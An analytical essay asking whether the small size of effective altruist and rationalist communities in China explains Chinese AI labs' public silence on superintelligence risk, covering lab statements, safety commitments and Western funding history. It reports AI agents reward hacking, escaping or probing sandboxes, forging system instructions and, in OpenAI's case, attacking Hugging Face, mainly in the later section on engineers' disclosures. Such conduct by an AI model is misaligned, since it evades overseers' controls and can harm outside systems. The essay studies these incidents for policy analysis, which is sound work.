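# Does the Small Size of Existential-Risk Communities in China Explain Its AI Labs' Silence on Superintelligence Safety?

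## What does the explanation claim, and what would have to be true?

American and British companies build the most capable AI systems, and several of the people who run them say publicly that the technology could escape human control and kill everyone. Chinese companies make models nearly as capable, but their founders rarely say this. Some observers attribute the difference to Chinese politics, others to the American lead in the technology. The community explanation is that Western talk of dangerous superhuman AI came out of two communities, effective altruism and the rationalists, that hardly exist in Chinese technology circles.

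Sam Altman, now chief executive of OpenAI, gave one of the best-known Western warnings in a 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, where he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He argued that a system merely indifferent to people could wipe them out while pursuing some other goal, because most goals can make use of resources that people are using now. He compared this to the way we wash our hands without wishing the bacteria any harm. He also worried that software that improves itself might seem to progress slowly for a long time and then suddenly speed up.

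Eleven years later, Kyle Chan (2026) quoted Altman's sentence in *China is scared of AI* to draw a contrast with China. Chan wrote that neither China's political leaders nor the founders of its AI companies issue such warnings, and that the worry is not part of Chinese tech culture. This is a broad generalization in a newspaper opinion piece, and events have already complicated it slightly. On 3 December 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a policy that lists loss of control among the risks it assesses, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), though this is much weaker than a founder saying that his own field might end humanity.

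A lab is "silent" here if it says little in public about the dangers of superintelligence or its plan for them. A silent lab may still do plenty of safety work, and its staff may speak publicly. In September 2026 a DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, wrote a widely read post about living alongside superhuman AI. DeepSeek neither backed him nor asked him to take it down, according to *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk. Liu feared that a few companies would hoard the best AI, which is a different worry from Altman's.

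### The basic terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A plague that killed one person in ten would probably not be an existential catastrophe, because the survivors could rebuild.

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches humans across most such work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, did much to popularise the term "superintelligence" with his best-selling book *Superintelligence*. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) summarised his argument that true artificial intelligence might be more dangerous than any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons. Many people who worry about superintelligence expect it to arrive through recursive self-improvement, in which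 AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. It does not require superintelligence. OpenAI's agents provided a small, recoverable example in July 2026, when they broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. A company can therefore write at length about loss of control without mentioning superintelligence, so readers of Chinese policy documents need to distinguish the two.

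Effective altruism is a movement, begun around 2010, whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Many of them work on global health or animal welfare. Others prioritize existential risk because they think extinction would not only kill everyone alive but also prevent the generations that might have followed.

The rationalist community grew up around the website LessWrong and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky. Its members care about clear reasoning and have worried about dangerous AI from early on. It shares many people and some funders with effective altruism, though plenty of people belong to only one of the two groups. Neither is big, even in the West. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes effective altruism and some related schools of thought as "very niche" in the West, though far more prominent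 there than in China.

### The Chinese developers

Six companies matter most on the Chinese side:

- DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, describes itself as a research team dedicated to exploring AGI, and releases open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.
- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and makes the GLM models.
- Moonshot, also in Beijing, makes the Kimi models.
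- MiniMax, in Shanghai, makes the M series, which has reached M4.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce group, makes Qwen, a large family of mostly open-weight models.
- Tencent, the owner of the messaging service WeChat, trains models of its own alongside its games and social media business.

Disbelief in AGI would explain the labs' silence without any appeal to the size of existential-risk communities, since people don't warn about a technology they don't expect, but it fits DeepSeek badly. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) recalls that several AI experts long insisted China was not "AGI-pilled", meaning roughly that its government and labs did not take the prospect of AGI seriously. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) reports on a transcript in which the founder appears to be pursuing an ultimate goal in AI rather than short-term gains,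 yet DeepSeek has not issued warnings about superintelligence.

### Three steps, and what would count against them

Spelled out, the community explanation goes like this:

1. Effective altruists and rationalists brought the danger of superintelligence into Western labs as a subject.
2. Those communities, along with the careers and money around them, are largely missing in China.
3. Their absence, and not something else, keeps Chinese labs quiet.

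Each of these could be false while the other two were true, so each needs its own evidence.

Altman's post fits the explanation's account of Western origins in both its timing and the reading it recommends. *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, a later repost on LessWrong, notes that he published the warning before OpenAI existed, and Altman recommended Bostrom's book as the best thing he had seen on the topic. But people can read a book without joining a community, and a book can reach Beijing much more easily than a social scene can. If Altman got the idea from print alone, his case supports the explanation less than it seems to.

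The claim about origins would be doubtful if Western labs with no ties to either community had reached the same fears on their own, say by watching their own systems misbehave. Meta is at best a weak example. Its AI research did not grow out of either group, and in November 2026 its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, warned in a post that humanity could lose control of self-improving AI. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reads his post as an implicit reaction to a claimed proof of a famous mathematical conjecture, produced with a rival company's model. On that reading, an AI's ability prompted the warning, not a social circle. But by late 2026 the subject was widely discussed in Silicon Valley, and Wang's post is not evidence of who first raised it there.

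*AI Safety in China*, a forum post by someone sympathetic to the cause, guessed that 10 to 20 people had jobs in AI safety in China, most of them expatriates and most of them effective altruists. A proper count could overturn this guess, since it would have to include people who do similar work under other names. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, whom a search for self-described effective altruists could easily miss.

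The Chinese community should be compared with the Western field of about 2015 rather than today's, which grew up alongside the labs. The Western field was tiny in 2015. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each. The large sum in the field was a $10 million gift from Elon Musk to the Future of Life Institute, for regranting to researchers. If so little money and so few people could set the agenda of Western labs, then the small size of the Chinese community does not by itself explain why Chinese labs are quiet. Someone defending the explanation has to add that the Western groups had something the Chinese ones lack, perhaps friendships with founders or the luck of starting before the labs did.

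The causal claim is the hardest to test because China and the West differ in language, law, government, business culture and access to chips, as well as in their number of effective altruists, and any of these differences could explain the labs' silence. A Chinese lab that knew the arguments, ran the tests and still said nothing would be evidence against the explanation. South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks'* (2025) describes something close to this. It reported that DeepSeek had tested its models internally for such risks, and that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, do not announce such findings. If that is right, DeepSeek's silence was not due to ignorance. But the report relies on one unnamed person, and the size of the communities could still matter because, besides spreading knowledge, they provide an audience that expects labs to publish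 and complains when they don't.

It would also count against the explanation if labs started to speak while the communities stayed as small. DeepSeek's December policy may be the beginning of that. At the highest risk tier, the company cannot publish weights without documented evidence of a safety margin, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). But conditions on releasing a model are not a plan for superintelligence, so a defender of the explanation could say that the labs are still silent on what matters most.

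The best evidence for this explanation would be a Chinese lab whose leaders have real ties to these communities and talk about superintelligence much more than leaders of other Chinese labs do.

### Rival causes, added causes and chains

The explanation usually comes with the claim that the lack of existential-risk communities does more to keep Chinese labs quiet than politics or regulation does. That comparison could be false even if the lack of communities matters a good deal.

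The competition is serious. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes a Beijing confident that it could simply pull the plug on a rogue system and round up the people responsible. Chinese state media, meanwhile, dismissed American calls for a slowdown as a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, as CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports, and a founder who echoed those calls might well pay for it. Chan himself mainly credits the technology gap, since Chinese companies think the dangerous moment is a long way off. Altman's post is awkward for Chan on this point. In 2015 Altman also thought superhuman machines were probably some way off, and he called it sloppy thinking to relax for that reason. (He had no AI lab to run at the time, which may have made it easier to say.)

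Ranking these causes requires knowing how they are connected. Suppose a Chinese lab makes no public statements about superintelligence, a similar Western lab makes ten a year, and the only possible causes of the gap are missing communities and politics. The table gives the number of statements the Chinese lab would make after various changes, under four assumptions about how the world works. All the numbers are invented.

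| Change in China | Only communities matter | Only politics matters | The two add up | Politics acts through communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Communities grow, politics stays the same | 10 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Politics loosens, communities stay small regardless | 0 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Politics loosens, communities are free to respond | 0 | 10 | 4 | 10 |

If only communities matter or only politics does, the two explanations are rivals, and evidence for one counts against the other. If their effects add up, we can say which contributed more. For example, communities might account for six of ten missing statements and politics for four. In the last column, politics keeps the communities small, and small communities leave the lab quiet, so the communities are an intermediate cause. Fixing either one would then close the whole gap, provided that the communities can respond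 when politics loosens, so it makes little sense to ask which did more.

The table leaves out the possibility that each cause is enough on its own to silence the lab. In that case, growing the communities or loosening political constraints alone would change nothing, and the lab would make the ten statements only if both happened. A lab full of worried engineers might still stay silent under a government that scorns talk of doom. Someone who saw the communities grow but heard no new statements could wrongly conclude that communities don't matter.

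ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* describes most of such a chain. China's 2016 Charity Law places charity work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and the rules make independent organisations hard to fund even where private money exists. A graduate who cares about AI risk therefore finds few paid posts and is expected to get a "real" job eventually. On this account, the main bottleneck is money rather than ideology, but politics is partly responsible for the shortage. The community explanation must add the last link, from a small field to quiet labs.

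Nobody can test the rows of the table by experiment, so the nearest substitute is to compare Chinese labs with one another. They operate under the same Party and largely the same rules, so if some talk about superintelligence safety far more than others, national politics alone can't be the reason. Timing is another check. If labs start talking soon after Beijing does, and the communities haven't grown, politics looks like the stronger cause. Xi Jinping mentioned "loss of control" in July 2026, as Chan notes, and DeepSeek's policy came out in December. That is weak evidence for politics, because it is only one pair of dates.

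## What do Chinese AI labs say about superintelligence, and what do they leave out?

The leaders of Chinese AI companies talk about superintelligence more than their reputation suggests, but mostly as something they hope to build. Two of the six main developers have named it as a goal. The dangers their people discuss publicly are usually smaller ones, such as lost jobs, hacking or biological weapons.

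A published safety plan deserves more weight than a founder's speech or an engineer's blog post, because outsiders can later check whether the company followed it. A speech shows what the company wants outsiders to think it believes, and a blog post may reflect only the engineer's views. Test results in a technical paper show what the company looked for, although the company chose which results to publish.

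### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Xi Jinping at a televised symposium in February 2025, and nobody from the company then addressed the public for months, according to Gizmodo's *I View the Impact It Could Have on Society Negatively*. The next to speak was Chen Deli, a senior researcher, in November 2025 at the Chinese government's World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. He was "extremely positive about the technology" but negative about its possible impact on society. He expected AI to threaten jobs within the next decade as it became good enough to replace people, and he wanted technology companies to act as society's "defender". Fortune's *Is China about to win the AI race* (2025) adds that Chen was representing Liang and asked companies to be "whistle-blowers" who tell the public which jobs are likely to go first.

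That makes Chen's speech almost a founder's statement, and it was a real warning from a company about its own product. But he was warning about unemployment. A country with mass unemployment can still change its policies, whereas people who have lost control of an AI system can't correct it. Gizmodo suspected that Chen was repeating the Party line. The venue gives that some support, though if it's true, the Party is willing to let a leading lab predict serious social harm from AI.

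DeepSeek has been clearer about its ambitions than about its fears. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reports that by June 2026 it hoped to at least double the size of every department and become a "driving force" in developing AGI. Its staff can apparently say more than its founder does, since Liu Shengyu published his September post about superhuman AI on his own blog.

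DeepSeek's practical safety advice is mostly about agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The company recommends limiting agents' permissions, isolating complex tasks and having a person approve significant operations, according to a September 2026 overview in Mint. DeepSeek also says that it does red-team testing throughout development, with testers deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

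### Alibaba and Z.ai

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave a 25-minute presentation in autumn 2025 on the company's path to AGI and then to superintelligence. The newsletter High Capacity, in an issue reposted on Personal Learnings, found the speech striking partly because Wu spelled out what he meant by AGI. The usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean something more mundane, as ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* points out, so a Chinese executive who promises "AGI" may mean less than an American listener assumes. Wu's definition left much less room for that misunderstanding. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, highlighted an October 2025 NBC News article that treated Alibaba's embrace of superintelligence as a challenge to the common view that China cares only about practical applications.

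Alibaba's published safety principles are far less ambitious than Wu's speech. Mint lists them as reliability, safety, privacy protection and human oversight, which could also apply to ordinary business software.

Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, has said in a podcast that the company's original aim was to explore what AGI ultimately is, not simply to make money. Tang Jie, a co-founder, has named superintelligence and recursive self-improvement as the company's goal, according to Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute who writes the newsletter AI Under Heaven. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* recounts that in June 2026 Tang told Elon Musk on X that, before the end of the year, China would have a model on a par with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, whose hacking ability had alarmed the White House.

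On 13 September 2026, Z.ai said it would spend about 60 per cent of the net proceeds from a $5 billion fundraising round on its next GLM models and a "fully self-training system", according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. That is close to $3 billion, though outsiders can't tell how much of it will go to self-training. A spending plan is better evidence of a company's intentions than talk of superintelligence, especially when the company is courting investors.

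Tang, a founder, has also come closer than any other leader of these companies to a warning about control. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he described recursive self-improvement as a critical path to AGI and argued that it could transform research while creating new risks for human oversight. Many Westerners who worry about AI fear this process most. His statement was still much milder than Altman's 2015 warning about the continued existence of humanity. Tang is trying to build what he is warning about, but so are the Western executives who warn about it, so that alone is no reason to discount what he said.

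### Tencent, Moonshot and MiniMax

Tencent's main voice on AI is Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who joined in December 2025 and now leads its work on large language models, according to Sinica's *In the Second Half of Tencent’s AI Journey* (2026). On 5 June 2026 he told a company conference that he wanted to build a long-term AGI organisation in China, with separate parts for basic model training, products and frontier research. Caijing's report on the event, *腾讯首席AI科学家姚顺雨：AI将走向多元而非单一路径* (2026), covers company culture, data and costs but includes no remarks about safety. In *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Jacques Thibodeau (jacquesthibs on LessWrong) writes that Yao has also called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

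By November Yao sounded more worried. At a scientific conference in Hong Kong, he said that the hacking abilities of AI models, and soon their biological abilities, would reach the point where they could well do harm. He wanted every Chinese company, and any other company that releases open models, to take safety and security seriously. The Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô reported his remarks in *Giám đốc khoa học của Tencent cảnh báo*. Tencent had released its Hy4 model days earlier. The company said it had removed data about exploiting software flaws from the training material, and that Hy4's biological abilities were well below its own high-risk threshold.

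A threshold like that is a basic part of a frontier safety policy, so Tencent has done at least some of the thinking such a policy requires. But Yao was talking about misuse, where an AI does what a dangerous person asks. Loss of control is a different problem, because a company could stop every terrorist from using its model and still be unable to shut the model down.

Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, says he chose the company's name because reaching AGI would be a moonshot. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, has described a route to AGI through models that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images. Both remarks appear in the newsletter on Personal Learnings. According to CNA, "Early Echoes of Self-Evolution", a 2026 article by MiniMax researchers, says that the company's M2.7 model could update its memory and build complex skills while running training experiments, and that the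 results fed back into the model's own learning.

In September 2026, Moonshot was reviewing its Kimi agents after researchers got them to explain how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons, according to Mint. The review was a response to an embarrassment, and it is weak evidence of what Moonshot would do with a much more capable system.

### Two sets of promises

In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments persuaded 16 AI companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Zhipu (now Z.ai) was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit. The organisers had approached other Chinese companies beforehand, and Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, cautions that their absence doesn't necessarily mean they weren't interested.

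In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic version of the Seoul commitments called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. An industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry led the effort, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the same ministry, announced the commitments. Singer compared the two texts and found some sentences with identical wording, which he takes as good reason to think that the Seoul text inspired the Chinese drafters.

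| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming for severe threats | Yes | Yes |
| Openness about what models can and can't do | Yes | Yes |
| Internal structures for safety | Yes | Yes |
| Security of data and critical infrastructure | Less detailed | More detailed |
| Safety measures for open-source projects | No specific line | A specific line |
| Red lines, and what the company will do on reaching them | The central promise | Not the focus |

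The last row matters most for superintelligence. Setting red lines goes further than promising to look for problems through red-teaming, because a company has to decide in advance what would make it stop. That forces it to think about systems more dangerous than the ones it has. Singer suggests that Chinese officials may have found red lines too restrictive when they wanted AI to lift the economy and didn't want to seem to be overregulating it.

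The similar wording may also hide different meanings. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warned that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally, even when both sides use the same terms. The extra detail about data and infrastructure fits that warning, since both are ordinary cybersecurity concerns and have little to do with AI escaping human control.

DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 stands out among the documents that signatories have published since, because its conditions for releasing model weights come close to the kind of red line that the Seoul signatories promised. But DeepSeek had signed only the Chinese text by the time of Singer's comparison. It published the policy two years after signing, so the promise alone probably didn't produce it. Z.ai's signature at Seoul shows that it was willing to promise red lines in 2024, but not where those lines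 are. The public ledger of software vulnerabilities that Z.ai kept and later took down was not a substitute for stating those lines.

### What engineers see, and what they publish

Chinese AI developers already face a control problem on a small scale. Colville visited DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba Cloud and several other companies in May 2026, and described the trip in *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, published by Lingua Sinica. A developer who trained agents told him that the main challenge was stopping them from hacking websites. The developer's team had written its own safety framework and drawn on the work of METR, an American institute that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Colville concluded that the labs were leading the way on safety in practice and that AGI was not their concern. He met only a few people at each company, all of them trying to make a good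 impression, so his account is weak evidence of what whole labs believe.

In October 2026 Colville reviewed what Chinese labs had disclosed in their technical papers and found one problem, reward hacking, in all of them. Reward hacking is when an AI scores well on a task without doing what its trainers wanted. In the best-known example, from 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and measured its performance in points. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon and keep hitting the same three targets, which earned it more points than human players, but it never finished the race. Ten years later, OpenAI named reward hacking as a main cause of its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

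In a June 2026 paper, Alibaba's Qwen team called reward hacking "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective". The labs differ in how much reward hacking they have admitted to. The table follows Colville's review. A sandbox is a closed-off computing environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems.

| Developer | What it has disclosed | What remains unclear |
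|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | A model reached GitHub, a site for sharing code, despite restrictions on its access; it also tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems | Colville calls DeepSeek the most forthcoming lab |
| Z.ai and Xiaomi | Agents used the network access that their sandboxes allowed to look for answers outside the test | Z.ai's vulnerability findings now go through state databases |
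| Moonshot | Kimi K3 sometimes crashed the company's systems during training | Whether it tends to leave the sandbox to look for answers |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8 tried to leave its sandbox for answers, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most inclined to do so | Whether any of the attempts succeeded |
| MiniMax | Models hacked their rewards when writing proofs and in training for realistic chatbots | Whether the problem extends to sandbox escapes |

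Ranking the companies by how bad these admissions sound would put the most candid one last. Alibaba's comparison is also weak because Alibaba ran the test itself and found that a competitor's model was the worst offender. Outside tests can fill some of the gaps. In August the American start-up Frontier Security put Kimi K3 in a misconfigured sandbox that let it reach a few selected websites, and the model went straight to GitHub.

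None of the papers describes an agent breaking out of a properly secured sandbox or harming another company's systems. Colville adds that no outside evaluator has produced evidence of this. But outsiders can't tell whether a Chinese lab has had no such accident or has kept one quiet. Many Chinese labs withhold details of their internal safety tests, as DeepSeek did with its evaluation of frontier risks in 2025. In the American case, the public first heard of the attack from Hugging Face, the victim, and only later from OpenAI.

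Even so, these papers make it hard to argue that Chinese engineers have never encountered the problem behind Western fears. Their agents pursue the wrong goal and get around restrictions to reach it. But the papers in Colville's review don't seem to discuss what happens when a system far more capable than its trainers behaves the same way.

A September 2026 paper called "The Last AI Built by Humans" comes closer to that question. Its authors are from TikTok's owner ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions. According to CNA, it describes five stages of recursive self-improvement. An AI first carries out improvement procedures designed by people, then starts to choose how to upgrade itself. Later it works out what new information or experience it needs, and in the last stage it keeps refining the methods it uses to improve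 AI. At every stage, the improvements must last beyond a single task and pass to the system's successors, unlike a chatbot's correction of one bad answer.

The paper proposes strict safeguards, including verified environments for testing each update before deployment. It also calls for a reliable way to tell whether a system is really improving, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself*, which notes that the paper has not been peer-reviewed. These proposals are sensible, but they assume that people can still judge the updates. After enough rounds of self-improvement, the system might understand the tests better than the testers do, which is what much of the Western worry is about.

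### Do the labs take AGI seriously but not superintelligence?

In his post of 21 November 2026, Thibodeau described his impression that Chinese AI companies are becoming, or already are, "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled" (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). He also warned that opinion can shift quickly.

The first half is a good description of what leaders say. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* found less discussion of AGI among Chinese companies than among American ones, and named Liang and Wu as exceptions. All six companies, or senior people at them, have now publicly said that they are aiming for AGI. The engineers Colville met were busier with agents that misbehaved, but people can work on immediate problems and still believe in their company's long-term goal.

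If the second half is about companies' stated goals, it is wrong about at least two of them. Wu presented a path to superintelligence a year before Thibodeau wrote, and Tang has named superintelligence as Z.ai's goal. Recursive self-improvement also makes it awkward to believe in human-level AI but not superintelligence. If an AI that matches human researchers can build a better AI, it's hard to see why progress would stop at the human level, unless computing power or something else ran out first. In June, *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* (Chow, 2026) was already describing Chinese developers' pursuit of self-improving AI.

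Thibodeau's claim is more plausible if "taking superintelligence seriously" means expecting it soon enough to worry about it. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that some engineers at leading Chinese labs regard an existential threat as remote because the technology is still immature. Someone can sincerely want to build superintelligence and still treat its dangers as a problem for the next decade, so Wu's speech is compatible with the engineers' calm. A better version of Thibodeau's claim would be that several Chinese companies have made superintelligence a goal without coming to fear it.

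### What is missing

No founder or chief executive of the six companies says in these accounts that superintelligence could kill everyone or permanently escape human control. Tang's remark about oversight comes closest. None of these leaders explains how a company would keep control of a system smarter than its engineers, or what would make it stop building one. DeepSeek's release conditions don't cover this, because a superintelligent system could be dangerous before release, inside the lab that made it.

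Chinese labs discuss AGI, recursive self-improvement, misuse and the bad behaviour of their own agents, and two of them openly want superintelligence. But their leaders don't tell the public how superintelligence could end in catastrophe or what they plan to do about that risk. Alibaba and Z.ai are the most puzzling cases, because the subject has already come up at both companies.

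## Did effective altruists and rationalists bring the subject into Western labs?

For the most part they did. People in or near the two communities introduced founders to investors, paid for safety research, took jobs at the labs and supplied much of the vocabulary that labs use for dangerous AI. DeepMind, the London company that Google bought in 2014, fits this account least well, because one of its founders was thinking about superhuman machines before effective altruism had a name. Worry about dangerous AI is also much older than either community.

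Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000, at first to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI. According to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, the institute changed direction in 2005, after its staff realised that a superintelligence could wipe people out. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, after discussing such ideas with members of the institute on mailing lists for more than a decade. So even a founder who had only read Bostrom had taken in a good deal of rationalist thinking.

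### Founders

Demis Hassabis first mentioned DeepMind in public in August 2010 at the Singularity Summit, a San Francisco Bay Area conference about superhuman AI. Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, reports that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, and that he mainly needed a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the event. DeepMind raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel. In Campos and Schiff's account, Yudkowsky himself introduced Hassabis and another founder, Shane Legg, to Thiel, who was also the main donor to Yudkowsky's institute. Either way, the first company whose stated mission was to build AGI found its first investor through the rationalists' circle.

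Taking money from that circle didn't require sharing its fears. Thiel had told the previous year's Summit that he worried less about a robot uprising than about a long wait for the Singularity, the moment when self-improving AI outpaces human understanding. A LessWrong *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind quotes Mallaby as saying that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd". Hassabis did share the assumption that AI would be safest if a single group built it, and he imagined gathering elite scientists at a secluded research centre to build it.

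Legg was closer to the rationalists. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong he called AI his number one risk for the century, and put the chance of human extinction within a year or so of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". He had also won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian branch of Yudkowsky's institute. But TIME reports that he forecast an even chance of human-level AI by 2028 after reading a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who was far more optimistic about superhuman machines than Yudkowsky. Legg was working as a software engineer at the time, and then went back to university to study AI. He might well have co-founded DeepMind and worried about AI's dangers even without Yudkowsky's writing.

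The founders took the danger seriously enough to bargain over it. According to one of Hodson's unnamed sources, before the sale they signed an agreement with Google that put any future AGI technology under an ethics board. All three founders reportedly sat on that board, so the agreement also protected their power.

OpenAI began partly as a reaction to DeepMind. Elon Musk tried to buy DeepMind in early 2014 and lost to Google. He had also fallen out with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who thought it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity. According to Mallaby, Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman later attended a DeepMind safety board meeting at SpaceX and used what they heard about the company's plans to set up a rival. The story suggests that both fear of AI and wounded pride led to OpenAI's founding, and it's hard to say how much each contributed.

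Bostrom's influence on OpenAI's founders is easier to see. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) notes that Musk praised *Superintelligence*, and Altman recommended it in the same 2015 post that contained his warning. Altman's reasoning in *Machine intelligence, part 1* also closely follows Bostrom's argument that an AI would have reason to protect itself and acquire resources because both help with almost any goal.

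Altman did not get the idea from print alone. At the end of his second post, he thanked several people for reading drafts of both, including Dario Amodei, then an AI researcher and now head of Anthropic; Holden Karnofsky, a leading funder of effective altruist causes; and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute. These acknowledgements don't show who first persuaded Altman, but they do show that members of both communities read his drafts before OpenAI existed.

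OpenAI's founders accepted that AI was dangerous but did not follow the rationalists' advice about it. When they launched the company in December 2015, Musk said that having many AIs was probably better than having a few, and Altman wanted the technology to be freely available. The rationalist blogger Scott Alexander objected in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which opens with a story that ends with both hemispheres blown up. OpenAI later retreated from openness, which Campos and Schiff attribute at least partly to its fear of what malicious people would do with powerful AI.

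Anthropic has the closest ties to the communities. Amodei attended OpenAI's founding dinner and led its safety team for a time, then left after 2020 to start Anthropic with his sister Daniela and other colleagues. A few years earlier he shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela. Open Philanthropy (2017), the foundation Karnofsky ran, disclosed this when it made a grant to OpenAI. The small Western groups of 2015 had little money, but some of their members were friends, housemates and future in-laws of people who later ran AI labs.

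### Money

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In March 2017 it announced a three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI. Karnofsky got a seat on OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were responsible for overseeing its safety and governance work.

Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, not from what OpenAI would do with the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week, encourage research on keeping AI systems under control, and improve OpenAI's connections with groups such as Bostrom's institute. The foundation also thought companies like OpenAI could raise the profile and legitimacy of work on AI risk. This comes close to a written plan for what the community explanation says happened.

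But the concern at OpenAI predated the grant. OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and the foundation already considered OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned" with it, including in their concern about advanced AI. The $30 million grant was also small compared with the $1 billion that Musk, Thiel, Altman and others had pledged, though they had paid only part of that.

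Effective altruists disagree about what the grant achieved. Some think it helped OpenAI succeed and so made AI more dangerous. Campos and Schiff credit Moskovitz with the reply that OpenAI would otherwise have raised the money slightly earlier or from other people, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy more say over safety. If Moskovitz is right, the money affected what OpenAI talked about but had almost no effect on whether it survived. No experiment could settle this, but the foundation planned to review the grant informally each year and more thoroughly at the end of the three years, when it would ask whether its involvement was tangibly helping OpenAI reduce the risks.

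Open Philanthropy gave much less to the older groups. Its *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) records just under $2 million for Bostrom's institute, and its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) records $3.75 million over three years for Yudkowsky's. The foundation explained that an organisation at the front of AI research might have far more influence than one that only studied the risks.

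Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested in AI labs and spread the idea that AI was dangerous. In August 2011 he told a physics conference in Copenhagen that machines smarter than humans would wipe us out. A physicist in the audience wrote in a blog post, *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), that she wished she had "something intelligent to tell him" but knew little about the topic. Clever outsiders generally knew about as little at the time. Tallinn's investment fund bought into DeepMind after the first round and came to own about 1 per cent of the company. Anthropic's announcements name him as the lead investor in its 2021 round, which Moskovitz also joined. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and prominent effective altruist since convicted of fraud, was the lead investor a year later.

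| Date | Source of the money | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Thiel | DeepMind | £1.4 million of an early £2 million |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million over three years |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | Bostrom's institute | $1,995,425 |
| October 2017 | Open Philanthropy | Yudkowsky's institute | $3.75 million over three years |
| 2021 | Investors led by Tallinn | Anthropic | $124 million |
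| 2022 | Investors led by Bankman-Fried | Anthropic | $580 million |

The Anthropic rows show the support that mattered most to a company's survival. A young company needs its first few hundred million dollars far more than its next few billion, and people who feared AI supplied much of that early money for Anthropic. An ordinary venture capitalist might have questioned why a start-up was spending so much time on existential risk.

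### Staff

By 2023 Open Philanthropy had granted $330 million for work on AI risk, according to Campos and Schiff. Much of this money funded fellowships, conferences, internships and training for young researchers, in a field that had no degree courses and few established employers. One programme, SERI MATS, paired newcomers with experienced mentors for six months. Another part of the network, 80,000 Hours, offers career advice based on effective altruist ideas.

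Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues begin their 2024 study of the field with an imaginary student whose path shows how this could work. She joins a university club, reads *Superintelligence*, and finds online forums about AI risk. She then decides to devote her career to the problem and takes a job at a company that builds large language models. The company now employs someone who thinks its product might kill everyone, even though it didn't seek out people with that view.

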